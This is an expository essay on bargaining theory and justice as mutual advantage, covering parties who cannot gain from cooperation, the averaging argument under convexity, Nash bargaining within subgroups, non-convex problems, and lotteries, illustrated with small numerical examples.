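Cooperation doesn't always require consent. Myerson describes a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, for an expected profit of 20. A manager who abuses the position succeeds only a quarter of the time but takes private benefits worth 30, and nobody else can tell which kind of manager is in charge.

A manager with no savings will be diligent only for a bonus of at least 120 on success, because diligence raises the chance of success by just a quarter and means giving up 30. The expected cost of the bonus is 60, which turns the investors' profit of 20 into a loss of 40. If the investors can also punish failure, they can pay a smaller bonus, but as long as the manager is free to turn down the job, they still expect to lose 10. No contract leaves both sides better off. (A manager who could stake 50 of their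 own money would change this, and each side could then expect to gain 10.)

If the manager can't refuse, the investors can pay nothing and threaten a punishment as bad for the manager as losing 120. They then make their profit of 20, and the manager expects to lose 60 even when diligent. Myerson calls this "a terrible solution" and compares it to drafting an unwilling manager. He suggests that industrialisation under Soviet communism may have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour.

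The investors and the manager still work together on the project, so in that sense people can cooperate without a joint gain. The participation argument covers only cooperation that each party could have declined. Even then, whether a party gains depends on what would happen to it if it declined. A man who hands his wallet to a robber is better off than if he had been shot, but he counts as having gained only if being shot is the disagreement point.

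### Justice as mutual advantage

Some philosophers have built theories of justice on the participation argument. They hold that the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would each have reason to accept, because everyone does better with them than without them. If that is all justice is, it might not cover people whom others have nothing to gain from.

Hume accepted something close to this. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would have a duty to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. In bargaining theory terms, the stronger side can already take whatever it wants, so no agreement could give it more than its disagreement payoff.

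Hume said that this was plainly our position towards animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position towards those peoples, and to abandon justice and even humanity. The philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills later made such exclusions central to their view of the social contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they interpret it as a set of historical agreements to maintain male dominance and white supremacy. Such an agreement can benefit everyone who is party to it.

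John Rawls also described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, but he had people choose its principles without knowing their own talents or position. This is like deciding whether to take part at the ex ante stage. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes Rawls's remark that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". People who didn't know whether they would be severely disabled would have a strong reason to provide for those who are. Yet in the work that Van Schoelandt cites, Rawls set this problem aside by assuming that all citizens can cooperate fully throughout their lives.

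In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier assumed that the bargainers know who they are. They start from what each could get without cooperating and divide the surplus that cooperation adds. Each party's concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up, and they choose the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Gauthier also argued that it is rational to keep such an agreement as well as make it, provided the others are rational too. His theory therefore derives moral duties from a bargain in which everyone gains, and people who can't add to the surplus have no part in it.

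### People with nothing to offer

Philosophers including Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum have objected to this exclusion. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, illustrates the objection with three people, A, B and C, who can benefit one another, and a fourth, D, who is too ill or disabled to contribute. If justice covers only those who contribute, the other three owe D nothing as a matter of justice. But most people think preventing someone like D from starving is one of the first things justice requires.

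To see where the exclusion comes from, suppose A, B and C would each produce 6 units alone and can produce 30 together, while D produces nothing.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Equal shares for all four | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Equal shares for contributors only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Sharing with D is a joint gain, because all four do better than they would without an agreement, so the participation argument gives no reason to exclude D. The other three have a reason to exclude D because they can do even better by making an agreement among themselves. Eriksson considers the reply that either arrangement benefits the contributors, so a theory of mutual advantage could accept either. She answers that self-interested people would have no reason to choose the one that gives them less.

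Peter Vanderschraaf tried to supply such a reason in *Strategic Justice* (2019). In his model, as Eriksson describes it, people meet in pairs over many rounds. In each pair, one person produces a good and decides how much of it to share. The other is sometimes active, and can destroy the good if the offer is too low, and sometimes inactive, and can do nothing. Everyone is inactive some of the time, so equal sharing works much like insurance, and everyone does better if producers always share equally than if they share only with active people. To enforce equal sharing, people give nothing to anyone who has failed to share with an innocent partner, and reject that person's offers. Even someone who met only inactive people when producing would benefit from the rule, as long as they were inactive themselves more than about 29 per cent of the time.

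Eriksson accepts that this gives people a reason to share with those who are temporarily ill. But if they can identify those who will never produce anything, they can do better by sharing only with everyone else. Punishment could enforce sharing with the permanently disabled too, but it could enforce almost any rule, and Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would set up this one. She also argues that requiring contributions only from those able to make them would add a moral assumption that doesn't come from mutual advantage.

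Van Schoelandt separates three claims that critics might be making. The first is that a system of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable. A single model in which it does, such as Vanderschraaf's, refutes this. The second is that such a system doesn't guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says that defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. The third is that protection is unlikely, and whether this is true depends on the conditions in which people actually bargain. Eriksson's argument bears most directly on the third claim, since it concerns what contributors would choose when they can tell who will never contribute.

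Another reply is that people underestimate what the vulnerable contribute. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a town full of ramps than in a town full of stairs, and Stephen Hawking contributed a great deal to physics. Buchanan had used a similar point against the contractarians, arguing that if society's design determines who can contribute, the choice of design is itself a question of justice. Eriksson notes that for self-interested contributors, ramps and rehabilitation are worth paying for only if the extra contributions exceed the cost.

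She makes the same kind of calculation for other supposed contributions. Some philosophers have suggested that severely disabled people add to the general level of trust in a society, but people don't have to be disabled to be trusting. Others count obeying the law as a contribution, but the other parties won't give much in return for the obedience of someone who could do little harm even by trying. We could define contributing so loosely that leaving others in peace is enough, but then D might get only peace in return, and D needs food.

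The contributors might also care about D's welfare. Eriksson reads Vanderschraaf's agents as purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes Vanderschraaf as saying that his account does "not presuppose that the members of society have only egoistic preferences". If A, B and C value D's welfare enough, they will prefer equal shares for all four, and the arrangement will be to their advantage in the broad sense of utility. But D's claim would then depend on their affection. Eriksson points out that many disabled children have parents who love them, but that after the parents die there may be nobody left who does.

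Gauthier accepted the exclusion. In a passage Van Schoelandt quotes, he told readers who objected on the basis of their moral intuitions to ask what weight such an objection could have "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice". This will persuade only those who already agree that morality must fit within that domain. Robert Sugden defends a milder position, that we have duties to help the vulnerable but they aren't duties of justice. This is close to Hume's view of the powerless creatures, and it implies that mutual advantage can explain at most part of what people owe one another.

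## If each party could gain separately, can all gain together?

In Eriksson's example, D could gain a lot but has nothing to offer. A party can also be in the opposite position, able to help others but unable to gain from any agreement, as Jack was with the pen that was worthless to him. One such party rules out a joint gain, however much the others could gain, so a theory that assumes a joint gain doesn't cover any of them.

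Theorists usually think this assumption sacrifices little generality. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes that it "rules out degenerate problems". Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, notes that most game theory papers simply make the assumption, though he prefers to test whether it holds.

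Treutlein defends the assumption as "not really a substantial restriction", for two reasons. First, a party that cannot gain has no reason to take part. Second, if F is convex, all the parties who could each gain without pushing anyone below the disagreement point can gain at the same time, so a theorist can leave out the other parties and study the bargain among those who can gain. The convexity claim has a short proof, but it is less clear that the other parties can be left out so easily.

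### The averaging argument

An outcome is harmless if it leaves no party below its disagreement payoff. Let S be the set of parties who could each gain in some harmless outcome, though not necessarily the same one. By the theorem, if F is convex and S has at least one member, a single harmless outcome makes every member of S better off.

To prove it, suppose S has k members. For each member i, pick a harmless outcome x⁽ⁱ⁾ in which i gains. Then draw one of these k outcomes at random, with equal chances. The expected payoffs are the average

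x̄ = (x⁽¹⁾ + … + x⁽ᵏ⁾)/k.

- The average is in F because F is convex. No other step uses convexity.
- The average is harmless because every party gets at least its disagreement payoff in each of the k outcomes.
- Every member gains, because member i gets more than dᵢ in x⁽ⁱ⁾ and at least dᵢ in all the others.

The chances don't have to be equal, as long as each of the k outcomes has a nonzero chance. The proof requires a finite number of members. Treutlein assumes this, although he thinks a universe large enough for his kind of cooperation is most likely infinite.

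The last step would fail if the outcomes weren't harmless, because one member's outcome could cancel another's gain. Vazirani describes a wireless router that can connect only one user at a time. The usual way of sharing the connection left some users with very low rates, so engineers let each user set a minimum, which serves as a disagreement payoff. Suppose two users would each get a rate of 10 if always connected, and each sets a minimum of 6. Either could exceed its minimum by taking more than 60 per cent of the time, but both can't, and splitting the time equally gives each only 5. Each could gain separately, but only at the other's expense, so neither is in S.

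The same argument appears in optimisation theory, where *Interior point of polyhedron* applies it to a set of points defined by linear inequalities. If each inequality holds strictly at some point of the set, then all of them hold strictly at the average of those points. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) calls an inequality that never holds strictly an "implicit equality". For a party j outside S, the requirement xⱼ ≥ dⱼ is an implicit equality, because every harmless outcome gives j exactly its disagreement payoff.

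### A case with three parties

Suppose that d = (0, 0, 0) and that three parties can also agree on any of the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −1 |

They can also agree on any lottery over these outcomes and d, so F is the convex hull of the four points, as *Rational Bargaining* (2026) explains. Party 3 never gets more than 0, so there is no joint gain. But party 1 gains in A, party 2 gains in B, and neither outcome harms anyone, so S consists of parties 1 and 2. A coin toss between A and B gives (2, 1, 0), which is better than d for both of them.

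Parties 1 and 2 would both prefer C to the coin toss, but C harms party 3. Since party 3 doesn't gain in any outcome, no lottery can make up for the harm. Even a 1 per cent chance of C leaves party 3 at −0.01. The harmless outcomes are therefore just the lotteries over d, A and B.

S is the largest group that can gain together without harming anyone, and it contains every other such group. If a group can gain together in a harmless outcome, each of its members gains in a harmless outcome and so belongs to S. *Recursively-Regular Subdivisions and Applications* (2013) gives the corresponding result for linear inequalities, that there is a single largest set of them that can hold strictly at the same time. (Without lotteries, there may be several largest groups, for example if two people want the same indivisible object.)

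When F is convex, there are three possibilities:

| Who is in S | What the parties can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A joint gain |
| Some parties but not all | A weak improvement but no joint gain |
| Nobody | No improvement, because d is already Pareto optimal |

We can therefore look for a joint gain one party at a time, by finding the most each could get in a harmless outcome. Here that is 4 for party 1, 2 for party 2 and 0 for party 3. Vazirani's test for parties who divide goods is a single calculation whose answer is positive exactly when all of them can gain. A similar calculation would be quicker here, but it would give zero without showing that party 3 was the reason.

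### Bargaining within the group

To reduce the problem to S, we hold everyone else at the disagreement point and let the members bargain over the harmless outcomes. The Nash bargaining solution is then the harmless outcome that maximises the product of the gains of the members of S alone:

∏ (xᵢ − dᵢ), taken over every i in S.

With party 3 left out, the product is no longer zero everywhere, because by the averaging argument there is at least one harmless outcome in which all members of S gain together. In the example, the product is highest at (2, 1, 0), the coin toss between A and B. In the case of Jack's worthless pen, S contains only Bill, so the rule gives Bill the pen, as Narahari's did.

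Treutlein adopts this definition when he lets parties choose what they would do if they failed to agree, since some of those choices could leave a party with nothing to gain. Holding some payoffs fixed while the other parties bargain also fits an axiom by Terje Lensberg that Treutlein finds very appealing. The axiom requires that if everyone has settled on a solution, and some parties then keep their payoffs while the rest renegotiate, the rest arrive at the same payoffs as before. It can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives in singling out the Nash solution.

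Other theorists restrict the product in similar ways. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, study how to divide items that may include chores as well as goods. If everyone who would like some share can gain while the others stay at zero, their rule maximises the product of the first group's gains. For goods that can't be split, *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) uses a rule that first maximises the number of people who get something they value, and then maximises the product for those people.

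### How much each member gains

The averaging argument shows that every member can gain, but the gains may be small. If the parties draw lots among the k members' favourite harmless outcomes, each member is guaranteed, on average, only 1/k of its best gain. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) calls this the midpoint rule. If k people want the same concert ticket, they can't all do better than that. But if each party can get anything from 0 to 1 regardless of what the others get, the lottery gives each of them 1/k, even though they could all get 1.

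The Nash solution gives every member at least a k-th of its best harmless gain. If we measure each member's gain in units that make its gain under the Nash solution 1, then, as with Bill and Jack, the members' gains in any harmless outcome add up to at most k. No member loses in member i's favourite harmless outcome, so i gains at most k there, and 1 is at least a k-th of that. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) states this guarantee for divisible goods, where each of N people gets at least 1/N of the value they would get from having everything. In a group of a million, however, a millionth of the best gain might not be worth the trouble of reaching an agreement.

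The members' gains can also change abruptly when another party joins S. Suppose the three parties discover a fourth outcome, worth (0, 0, 0.01). Party 3 is now in S, and the Nash solution gives equal chances to A, B and the new outcome.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fourth outcome | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With the fourth outcome | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.003 |

Parties 1 and 2 each lose a third of their gains, even though party 3 would gain only a hundredth as much from the new outcome as it would lose from C. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so a possible gain of 0.01 for party 3 counts as much as a possible gain of 100 would.

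Treutlein notes that the Nash solution is continuous, so a small error in describing the problem should change the answer only slightly. This is true when everyone can gain, but not when a party is outside S or on its border. For example, if C left party 3 no worse off, parties 1 and 2 would choose it and get 3 each. If C made party 3 worse off by just 0.001, they would be back to 2 and 1. With the fourth outcome available, they could compensate party 3 for that small harm by giving this outcome about a one-in-eleven chance, and each could still get about 2.7. So the other parties may be better off when party 3 has something to gain, because they can then compensate it.

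### The consent of those who cannot gain

Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Party 3 can therefore block C, which limits parties 1 and 2 to outcomes that don't harm party 3. But party 3 can also block the coin toss between A and B, and since it gets 0 either way, it has no reason to consent. If party 3 had no veto, its indifference wouldn't matter, but then nothing in the model would stop the other two from choosing C.

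Reducing the problem to S therefore assumes that party 3 has a veto but uses it only when it would otherwise lose. (A law against harming party 3 would do instead of a veto, but it would have to come from outside the bargain.)

This makes it hard to combine Treutlein's two reasons. In his bargaining model, a single refusal sends everyone back to the disagreement point. So if parties who cannot gain won't take part, the members of S can't gain either. He acknowledges that the model is unrealistic here, because a smaller group could cooperate without the others. But that group would have to go without anything the others could have done for it.

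Treutlein observes that when more than two parties trade, the benefits can run in a circle, with each party helped by one it does not help in return. Suppose party 1 can help party 2, party 2 can help party 3, and party 3 can help party 1, and that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If all three help, each gains 2.

Now suppose that party 3 has nothing to offer party 1.

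| Cost to party 1 of helping | Who is in S | Payoffs if parties 1 and 2 help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | (−1, 2, 3) |
| 0.01 | Nobody | (−0.01, 2, 3) |
| 0 | Parties 2 and 3 | (0, 2, 3) |

Party 1 gains nothing by helping, so if helping lowers its payoff at all, it doesn't help in any harmless outcome. Party 2 then receives nothing and would fall below its disagreement payoff if it helped party 3, so neither of them can gain. If helping doesn't lower party 1's payoff, parties 2 and 3 can both gain, but only if party 1 chooses to help despite getting no benefit. Party 3 gains the most in that case, although it helps nobody. Whether a party belongs to S depends on what it could receive, not on what it contributes.

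Parties 2 and 3 can't reward party 1 for its help. If they could give party 1 anything it valued without falling below their own disagreement payoffs, it would gain in a harmless outcome and would already be in S. In general, the others have no harmless way to reward a party outside S.

### When gains can spread

This problem doesn't arise if every party values money and can pay the others, because anyone who gains can share a little of the gain with everyone else. Kıbrıs gives a more general condition, "strict d-comprehensiveness". It implies that if some harmless outcome is better than disagreement for even one party, another outcome is better than disagreement for all of them, so S contains either everyone or nobody. Kıbrıs imposes this condition only on a special class of problems, and the three-party example doesn't satisfy it.

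Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove a similar result for people dividing items that can be split into any fractions. If one person can gain without harming anyone, so can everyone who would like some share of the items. Their proof starts from a single outcome in which one person gains and nobody loses, whereas the averaging argument needs one such outcome for each member. The person who gains in that outcome first takes a tiny fraction of everyone else's share, and so holds a little of every item. Anyone who wants a share but has not yet gained would benefit from some small change to what they have. This is because the model assumes diminishing or constant returns, so if no small change helped, no large change would either. The first person supplies whatever these changes require, and still gains if the changes are small enough.

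People who don't want any share may still have to cooperate. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, the first of two people values item a at 6 and item b at 2, while the second doesn't care about a and dislikes b. The second person loses nothing by keeping two thirds of a, but the first then gets only 4 of a possible 8. Bogomolnaia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people who are indifferent between their favorite bundles choose the cheapest, so the second person leaves all of a to the first.

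### When nobody is in S

Another example from the same paper shows how the last chance of a gain can disappear. Two people must divide two chores and one good, which is worth λ to each of them. They can split all three items.

| | Chore a | Chore b | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −3 | λ |
| Person 2 | −2 | −1 | λ |

They do best if person 1 does chore a and person 2 does chore b, so that each loses 1 from doing a chore. If λ = 3 and they share the good equally, each gains 0.5 overall. If λ = 2, the same division leaves each with a gain of 0. Person 1 could still gain 2 by taking the whole good and leaving both chores to person 2, but person 2 would lose 3. If they swapped roles, person 2 could gain and person 1 would lose.

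When λ = 2, the two payoffs never add up to more than 0, so any gain for one person is a loss for the other. Both would like a better deal, but S is empty, so neither can propose a change that the other has reason to accept.

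## What if outcomes cannot be mixed?

The averaging argument uses convexity once, to assume that parties who can reach several outcomes can also reach the average of those outcomes. If they can't, there might be an outcome for each party that benefits it without harming the others, but no outcome that benefits everyone. How much the argument proves therefore depends on what means parties have of mixing outcomes and how often they lack them.

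### Four ways to mix

Suppose two sisters inherit a holiday cottage. Each would get a payoff of 1 from having it to herself, and neither will share it. If they can't agree, it stays empty and both get 0. The possible payoffs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but the sisters would like something like (½, ½).

The sisters could toss a coin for it, like the two people with a single concert ticket. This works if both can see the result and value gambles at their expected utility.

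They could also take turns, each having the cottage in alternate years. Shares of time then replace probabilities, as long as a year at the cottage is worth the same whoever had it the year before. The sisters also have to be fairly patient, because the one who goes first gets more of the total value. If each values next year's use at 90 per cent of this year's, the first gets about 53 per cent and the other 47. Taking turns doesn't work for something that people can use only once, such as a donated kidney.

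If they had inherited a field instead, they could divide it. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the simplest model of divisible goods, in which a fraction of a good gives a person that fraction of the whole good's value. Half of one allocation combined with half of another is then worth exactly the average of the two. With diminishing returns, the combination is worth at least that much. With increasing returns, as with a bridge that is useless when half built, it can be worth less.

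Finally, one sister could keep the cottage and pay the other. Nash noted that if both parties value money in proportion to its amount, payments turn an irregular set of possible gains into a triangle. If Bill and Jack's utilities were sums of money, they would choose a trade with the highest total gain, such as the one that gives Bill 14 and Jack 4. Bill would then pay Jack 5, so that each gained 9. By changing the payment, they could reach any other split of the 18.

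Parties often have none of these options. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, point out that a finite list of possible allocations gives a finite set of payoff vectors, with gaps between them. They add that the feasible set is also likely to be non-convex when one party's activity strongly affects another's. For example, if even a little pollution drives away a hotel's guests, a nearby factory that runs at half capacity may lose output and still leave the hotel empty.

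The standard economic example is a market with two sellers, which *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2015) traces to a 1960 article by Bishop. Suppose customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs the first firm nothing to make and the second firm 4 dollars. Alone in the market, the first firm would charge 5 dollars and earn 25, while the second would charge 7 dollars and earn 9. If they took equal turns as the only seller, they would average 12.50 and 4.50. If they served the market together, they would have to charge a single price, which would be too high for the first firm or too low for the second. If the first firm earned 12.50 this way, the second could earn at most about 3.95.

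### Separate coins are not enough

In Treutlein's formal model, each party can randomise, but only independently of the others. He writes that the resulting feasible set is "by construction a simplex, and hence convex and compact". A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in another number of dimensions. The set need not be a simplex, but it is convex if utilities are additively separable, which means that each party makes its own contribution to everyone's payoffs and these contributions are added together. The parties can then reach any average of two outcomes if each independently mixes its own actions from those outcomes with the same probabilities, because their expected contributions add up to that average.

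This isn't true of games in general. Suppose Eve and Finn want to spend an evening together. Eve prefers the concert and Finn prefers the film, but neither will enjoy the evening if they go to different places. Eve's payoff is listed first.

| | Finn goes to the concert | Finn goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| Eve goes to the concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Eve goes to the film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Either of them can also call the evening off, and then both stay at home and get 1, so the disagreement point is d = (1, 1). Going to the concert together makes Eve better off than staying at home and leaves Finn no worse off, while going to the film does the reverse. If they toss one coin and both follow it, each expects 1.5.

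Now suppose that they have to randomise separately. Eve goes to the concert with probability p and Finn with probability q. The chance that they meet at the concert is a = pq, and the chance that they meet at the film is b = (1 − p)(1 − q). The square root of a product of two numbers is never more than their average, so

√a ≤ (p + q)/2 and √b ≤ (2 − p − q)/2.

Adding these gives √a + √b ≤ 1. A shared coin makes a and b both ½, so √a + √b is about 1.41, and no pair of separate coins can reproduce it.

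Eve expects 2a + b and Finn expects a + 2b. Suppose they are at least as likely to meet at the concert as at the film, and let t = √b. Then t is at most ½ and √a is at most 1 − t, so Finn's payoff satisfies

a + 2b ≤ (1 − t)² + 2t² = 1 − t(2 − 3t).

This is never more than 1, because t is at most ½. If they are more likely to meet at the film, Eve gets no more than 1, by the same argument. Separate randomisation can therefore never make both of them better off than staying at home.

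| How they choose | Eve expects | Finn expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both always go to the concert | 2 | 1 |
| Each goes to the concert with probability 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both follow one coin | 1.5 | 1.5 |

It doesn't help if they sometimes call the evening off, because both get 1 when they do, and at least one of them expects 1 or less when they don't.

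Eve and Finn can each gain without harming the other, but they cannot both gain unless they use a shared coin to choose between outcomes. The averaging theorem does not apply here because (2, 1) and (1, 2) are feasible but the point halfway between them is not. Utilities are not additively separable either, since Eve's going to the concert is worth something to Finn only if he goes too.

The gap matters little for Treutlein's report, since many of his results assume additive separability anyway and he later lets the feasible set be any compact convex set. But his argument that little is lost by assuming a joint gain doesn't cover every game in his original definition. To cover a game like Eve and Finn's, he would have to add a shared coin or assume convexity.

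### When only one can have it

Take away the coin, the turns and the payments, and the two sisters are in a similar position. Either could have the cottage without making the other worse off than if it stayed empty, but they can't both gain. (Some political scientists explain wars over indivisible stakes in the same way.)

If the feasible set were convex, there would be a single largest group of parties who could all gain together. Here there are two such groups, each of one sister, and we can't use the product of the sisters' gains to choose between them because it is always zero.

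Computer scientists meet this problem when they design rules for dividing inheritances. The maximum Nash welfare rule chooses the allocation with the highest product of utilities. Caragiannis and colleagues describe its use on Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, which adopted it in 2016. A user had tested the site's previous method with three people and five equally valuable goods, and asked why it gave one person three goods and the others one each. The Nash rule gives two people two goods each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 is more than 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.

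If no allocation gives everyone something they value, the rule maximises the product for a largest group of people who can all get something, and gives everyone else nothing. Suppose there are two paintings and three people who each value both. Two people then get one painting each, but any two of the three form a largest group, and the rule doesn't determine which pair to choose.

Caragiannis and colleagues show that their results hold whichever group is chosen. With additive valuations, the allocation is always Pareto optimal and "envy-free up to one good", which means that if one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's share would end the envy. The allocation of paintings meets this condition even though one person gets nothing, because each of the others has only one painting. This is a weak guarantee for that person, who could have had a painting if a different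 group had been chosen. In the convex case, by contrast, people outside the group of gainers can't gain in any harmless outcome.

Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, make the same distinction between the two kinds of problem. They call a problem "positive-admitting" if some allocation gives everyone positive utility, which means that everyone can gain if they all start with nothing. For these problems, they consider rules that maximise a continuous function of people's utilities, where the function rises whenever anyone's utility does. They prove that, of these rules, only the Nash rule always limits envy to a fixed number of goods, however large that number is. The result holds even if all the goods are identical. For other problems, they note, the Nash rule needs extra tie-breaking to keep envy within one good.

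Caragiannis and colleagues think such cases are highly unlikely in practice. This is plausible for an inheritance of thirty pieces of furniture, but less so for jobs, flats or organs, where there are often more claimants than goods.

### Nash's solution without convexity

Economists have extended Nash's theory to non-convex sets, but most still assume a joint gain. Conley and Wilkie assume one, as do Xu and Yoshihara (2020) for every problem in their survey, *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*. This assumption excludes more problems when sets are non-convex, because a joint gain no longer follows from each party being able to gain separately. *Rational Bargaining* is an exception, requiring only that each party could gain in some outcome, not necessarily the same one.

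Even when every party can gain, several outcomes may tie for the highest product of gains. In an example from Xu and Yoshihara, two parties can gain (3, 12), (6, 6) or (9, 4), or anything worse than one of these, and all three products are 36. Such a tie can't happen if the set of possible gains is convex. If the parties could toss a coin between (3, 12) and (9, 4), their expected gains would be (6, 8), with a product of 48.

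One response is to accept the tie. Kaneko proposed in 1980 that the solution be the whole set of outcomes with the highest product, and showed that versions of Nash's requirements for sets of outcomes, together with a continuity condition, lead to it. Xu and Yoshihara point out that the continuity condition is unnecessary. In the example, this solution narrows the choice to the three outcomes, but the parties still have to agree on one of them.

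Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, instead considered rules that always name a single outcome. As Qin and colleagues explain, he showed that if such a rule leaves every party better off, doesn't depend on the units of utility and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must pick an outcome that maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

for some α between 0 and 1. If α is ½, this is Nash's own product, and other values favour one party. The theorem doesn't say how to break ties. Symmetry can't always break them either. If the only efficient gains are (2, 1) and (1, 2), a rule that names one outcome has to favour somebody, unless it picks something wasteful such as (1, 1).

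Two other proposals select a single outcome in Xu and Yoshihara's example. One is their own, which compares each party's gain with the most that party could get, 9 for the first and 12 for the second. The outcome (6, 6) gives the first party two thirds of its maximum and the second party half, while every other outcome leaves one of them with only a third, so their proposal selects (6, 6).

Conley and Wilkie's method starts from what would be the Nash solution if lotteries were possible, (6, 8), and moves in a straight line towards the disagreement point until it reaches a feasible outcome, (4.5, 6). This outcome wastes 1.5 of the first party's possible gain, since (6, 6) is also feasible and gives the second party just as much. However, the method always gives a single answer, and a small change in the feasible set never makes that answer jump.

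A non-convex problem can still have a unique best outcome. Qin and colleagues take the logarithm of each party's gain, which turns the product into a sum. They prove that the best outcome is unique for every value of α exactly when the frontier of these logarithms bulges outwards everywhere, with no dents or straight stretches that could produce a tie. This condition is weaker than convexity. They show that bargaining between two sellers with different costs meets it under standard assumptions, as does bargaining between employers and employees. In those cases Nash's theory gives a definite answer without lotteries.

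None of these methods helps the two sisters. Every outcome has a product of zero, so Kaneko's solution includes leaving the cottage empty. Conley and Wilkie's method would start from (½, ½) and move back to (0, 0), so its solution would be to leave the cottage empty, but they exclude such cases.

### After the coin has landed

Tossing a coin may not solve the sisters' problem because, as Conley and Wilkie argue, people leave the bargaining table with the result of a lottery and not with the lottery itself. They imagine two free people who toss a coin to decide which one will be the other's slave. Each might prefer this gamble to both staying free, and it treats them equally before the toss. But nobody would call the result an equal society, and without a binding contract the loser would refuse to become a slave.

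This objection is strongest when the loser ends up worse off than without an agreement. That never happens in the averaging argument, because the lottery includes only harmless outcomes. The sister who loses the toss has no cottage, but she wouldn't have had one without an agreement either.

The sister who loses the toss has no reason to accept the result, however. If she can insist on a second toss, she expects to gain ½ from it. Both sisters expect to gain before the toss, but the loser ends up with no gain, so they need some way to bind themselves to the result in advance. Taking turns is easier to sustain, because the sister who has to wait this year would lose next year's turn by breaking the agreement.

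Others doubt that lotteries suit the situations theorists apply them to. Caragiannis and colleagues consider random allocation "hardly appropriate" when people will use the outcome only once, as on Spliddit. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier argument that lotteries are impractical in bargaining between employers and employees. Lotteries may still be possible in such cases, but these objections mean that a theorist who assumes a convex feasible set is assuming something about the parties' circumstances.

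*Rational Bargaining* raises a different problem. Suppose an arbitrator must give a single item to one of two people and values gambles at their expected utility. To the arbitrator, a coin toss is then worth the average of the two allocations, so it can't be better than both. Yet the Nash solution selects the toss over both allocations. The paper concludes that a rational group should instead maximise the sum of the parties' gains, after rescaling them so that each party's best possible gain is 1. Under this rule, giving the item to either person is as good as tossing a coin.

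That argument concerns which outcome a group should choose, not whether a joint gain exists. A joint gain does exist, because both people prefer the toss to getting nothing. If the arbitrator hands the item to one of them, the other gains nothing and has no reason to take part. The paper also suggests that people may like a public toss partly because of the procedure itself. Losing a fair draw may be less painful than being passed over, and winning may be more enjoyable if the other person had a chance. If so, a public toss is a different outcome from a secret one and could be better for both.

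### People who don't average

Even if the parties can bind themselves to a lottery, F is convex only if they value lotteries at their expected utility. Suppose each party treats a probability of p as if it were p², so an even chance counts as a quarter. With d = (1, 1), a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is then worth ¼ × 4 = 1 to each party instead of 2, so neither prefers it to disagreement.

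A lottery can still appeal to everyone even if they don't value it at its average payoff. When Eve and Finn toss a coin between the concert and the film, neither can get less than 1, and each has an even chance of getting 2. If they discount the chance in the same way, the toss is worth 1 + ¼ = 1.25 to each, which is still better than staying at home. In general, when the disagreement payoffs are certain, a lottery over harmless outcomes gives each member a chance of something better with no risk of anything worse, so anyone who likes that kind of offer will accept it.

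Someone who judges every gamble by its worst result would value the toss at exactly 1, and someone who hates leaving an evening to chance might value it at less. For such people, the fact that each party can gain separately does not guarantee that all can gain together, even with a fair coin.

### No common coin

Parties who cannot communicate may have no coin that they can all see, but a less reliable signal is sometimes enough. Suppose Eve and Finn each receive a separate hint, equally likely to point to the concert or the film, and their hints agree with probability r. If both follow their hints, each expects 1.5r, which is better than staying at home if r is more than two thirds. If the hints are unrelated, r is ½ and each expects 0.75, the same as if they flipped separate coins.

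In Treutlein's model of cooperation in a large universe, the agents live too far apart to observe a common event, such as a coin toss, that they could use to coordinate their actions. This doesn't reduce the expected payoffs they can achieve if their utilities are additively separable, because each agent's expected payoff then depends only on how likely each agent is to take each action, not on whether their choices coincide. The lack of a shared event matters when actions are valuable only in combination, as they are for Eve and Finn.

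Distant agents might then hold a lottery using a fact they can all work out, such as whether a particular digit of π is even. But they would have to choose the same digit without communicating, and any agent who worked out the digit before committing would already know whether it had won.

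## Better than what? Which disagreement point counts?

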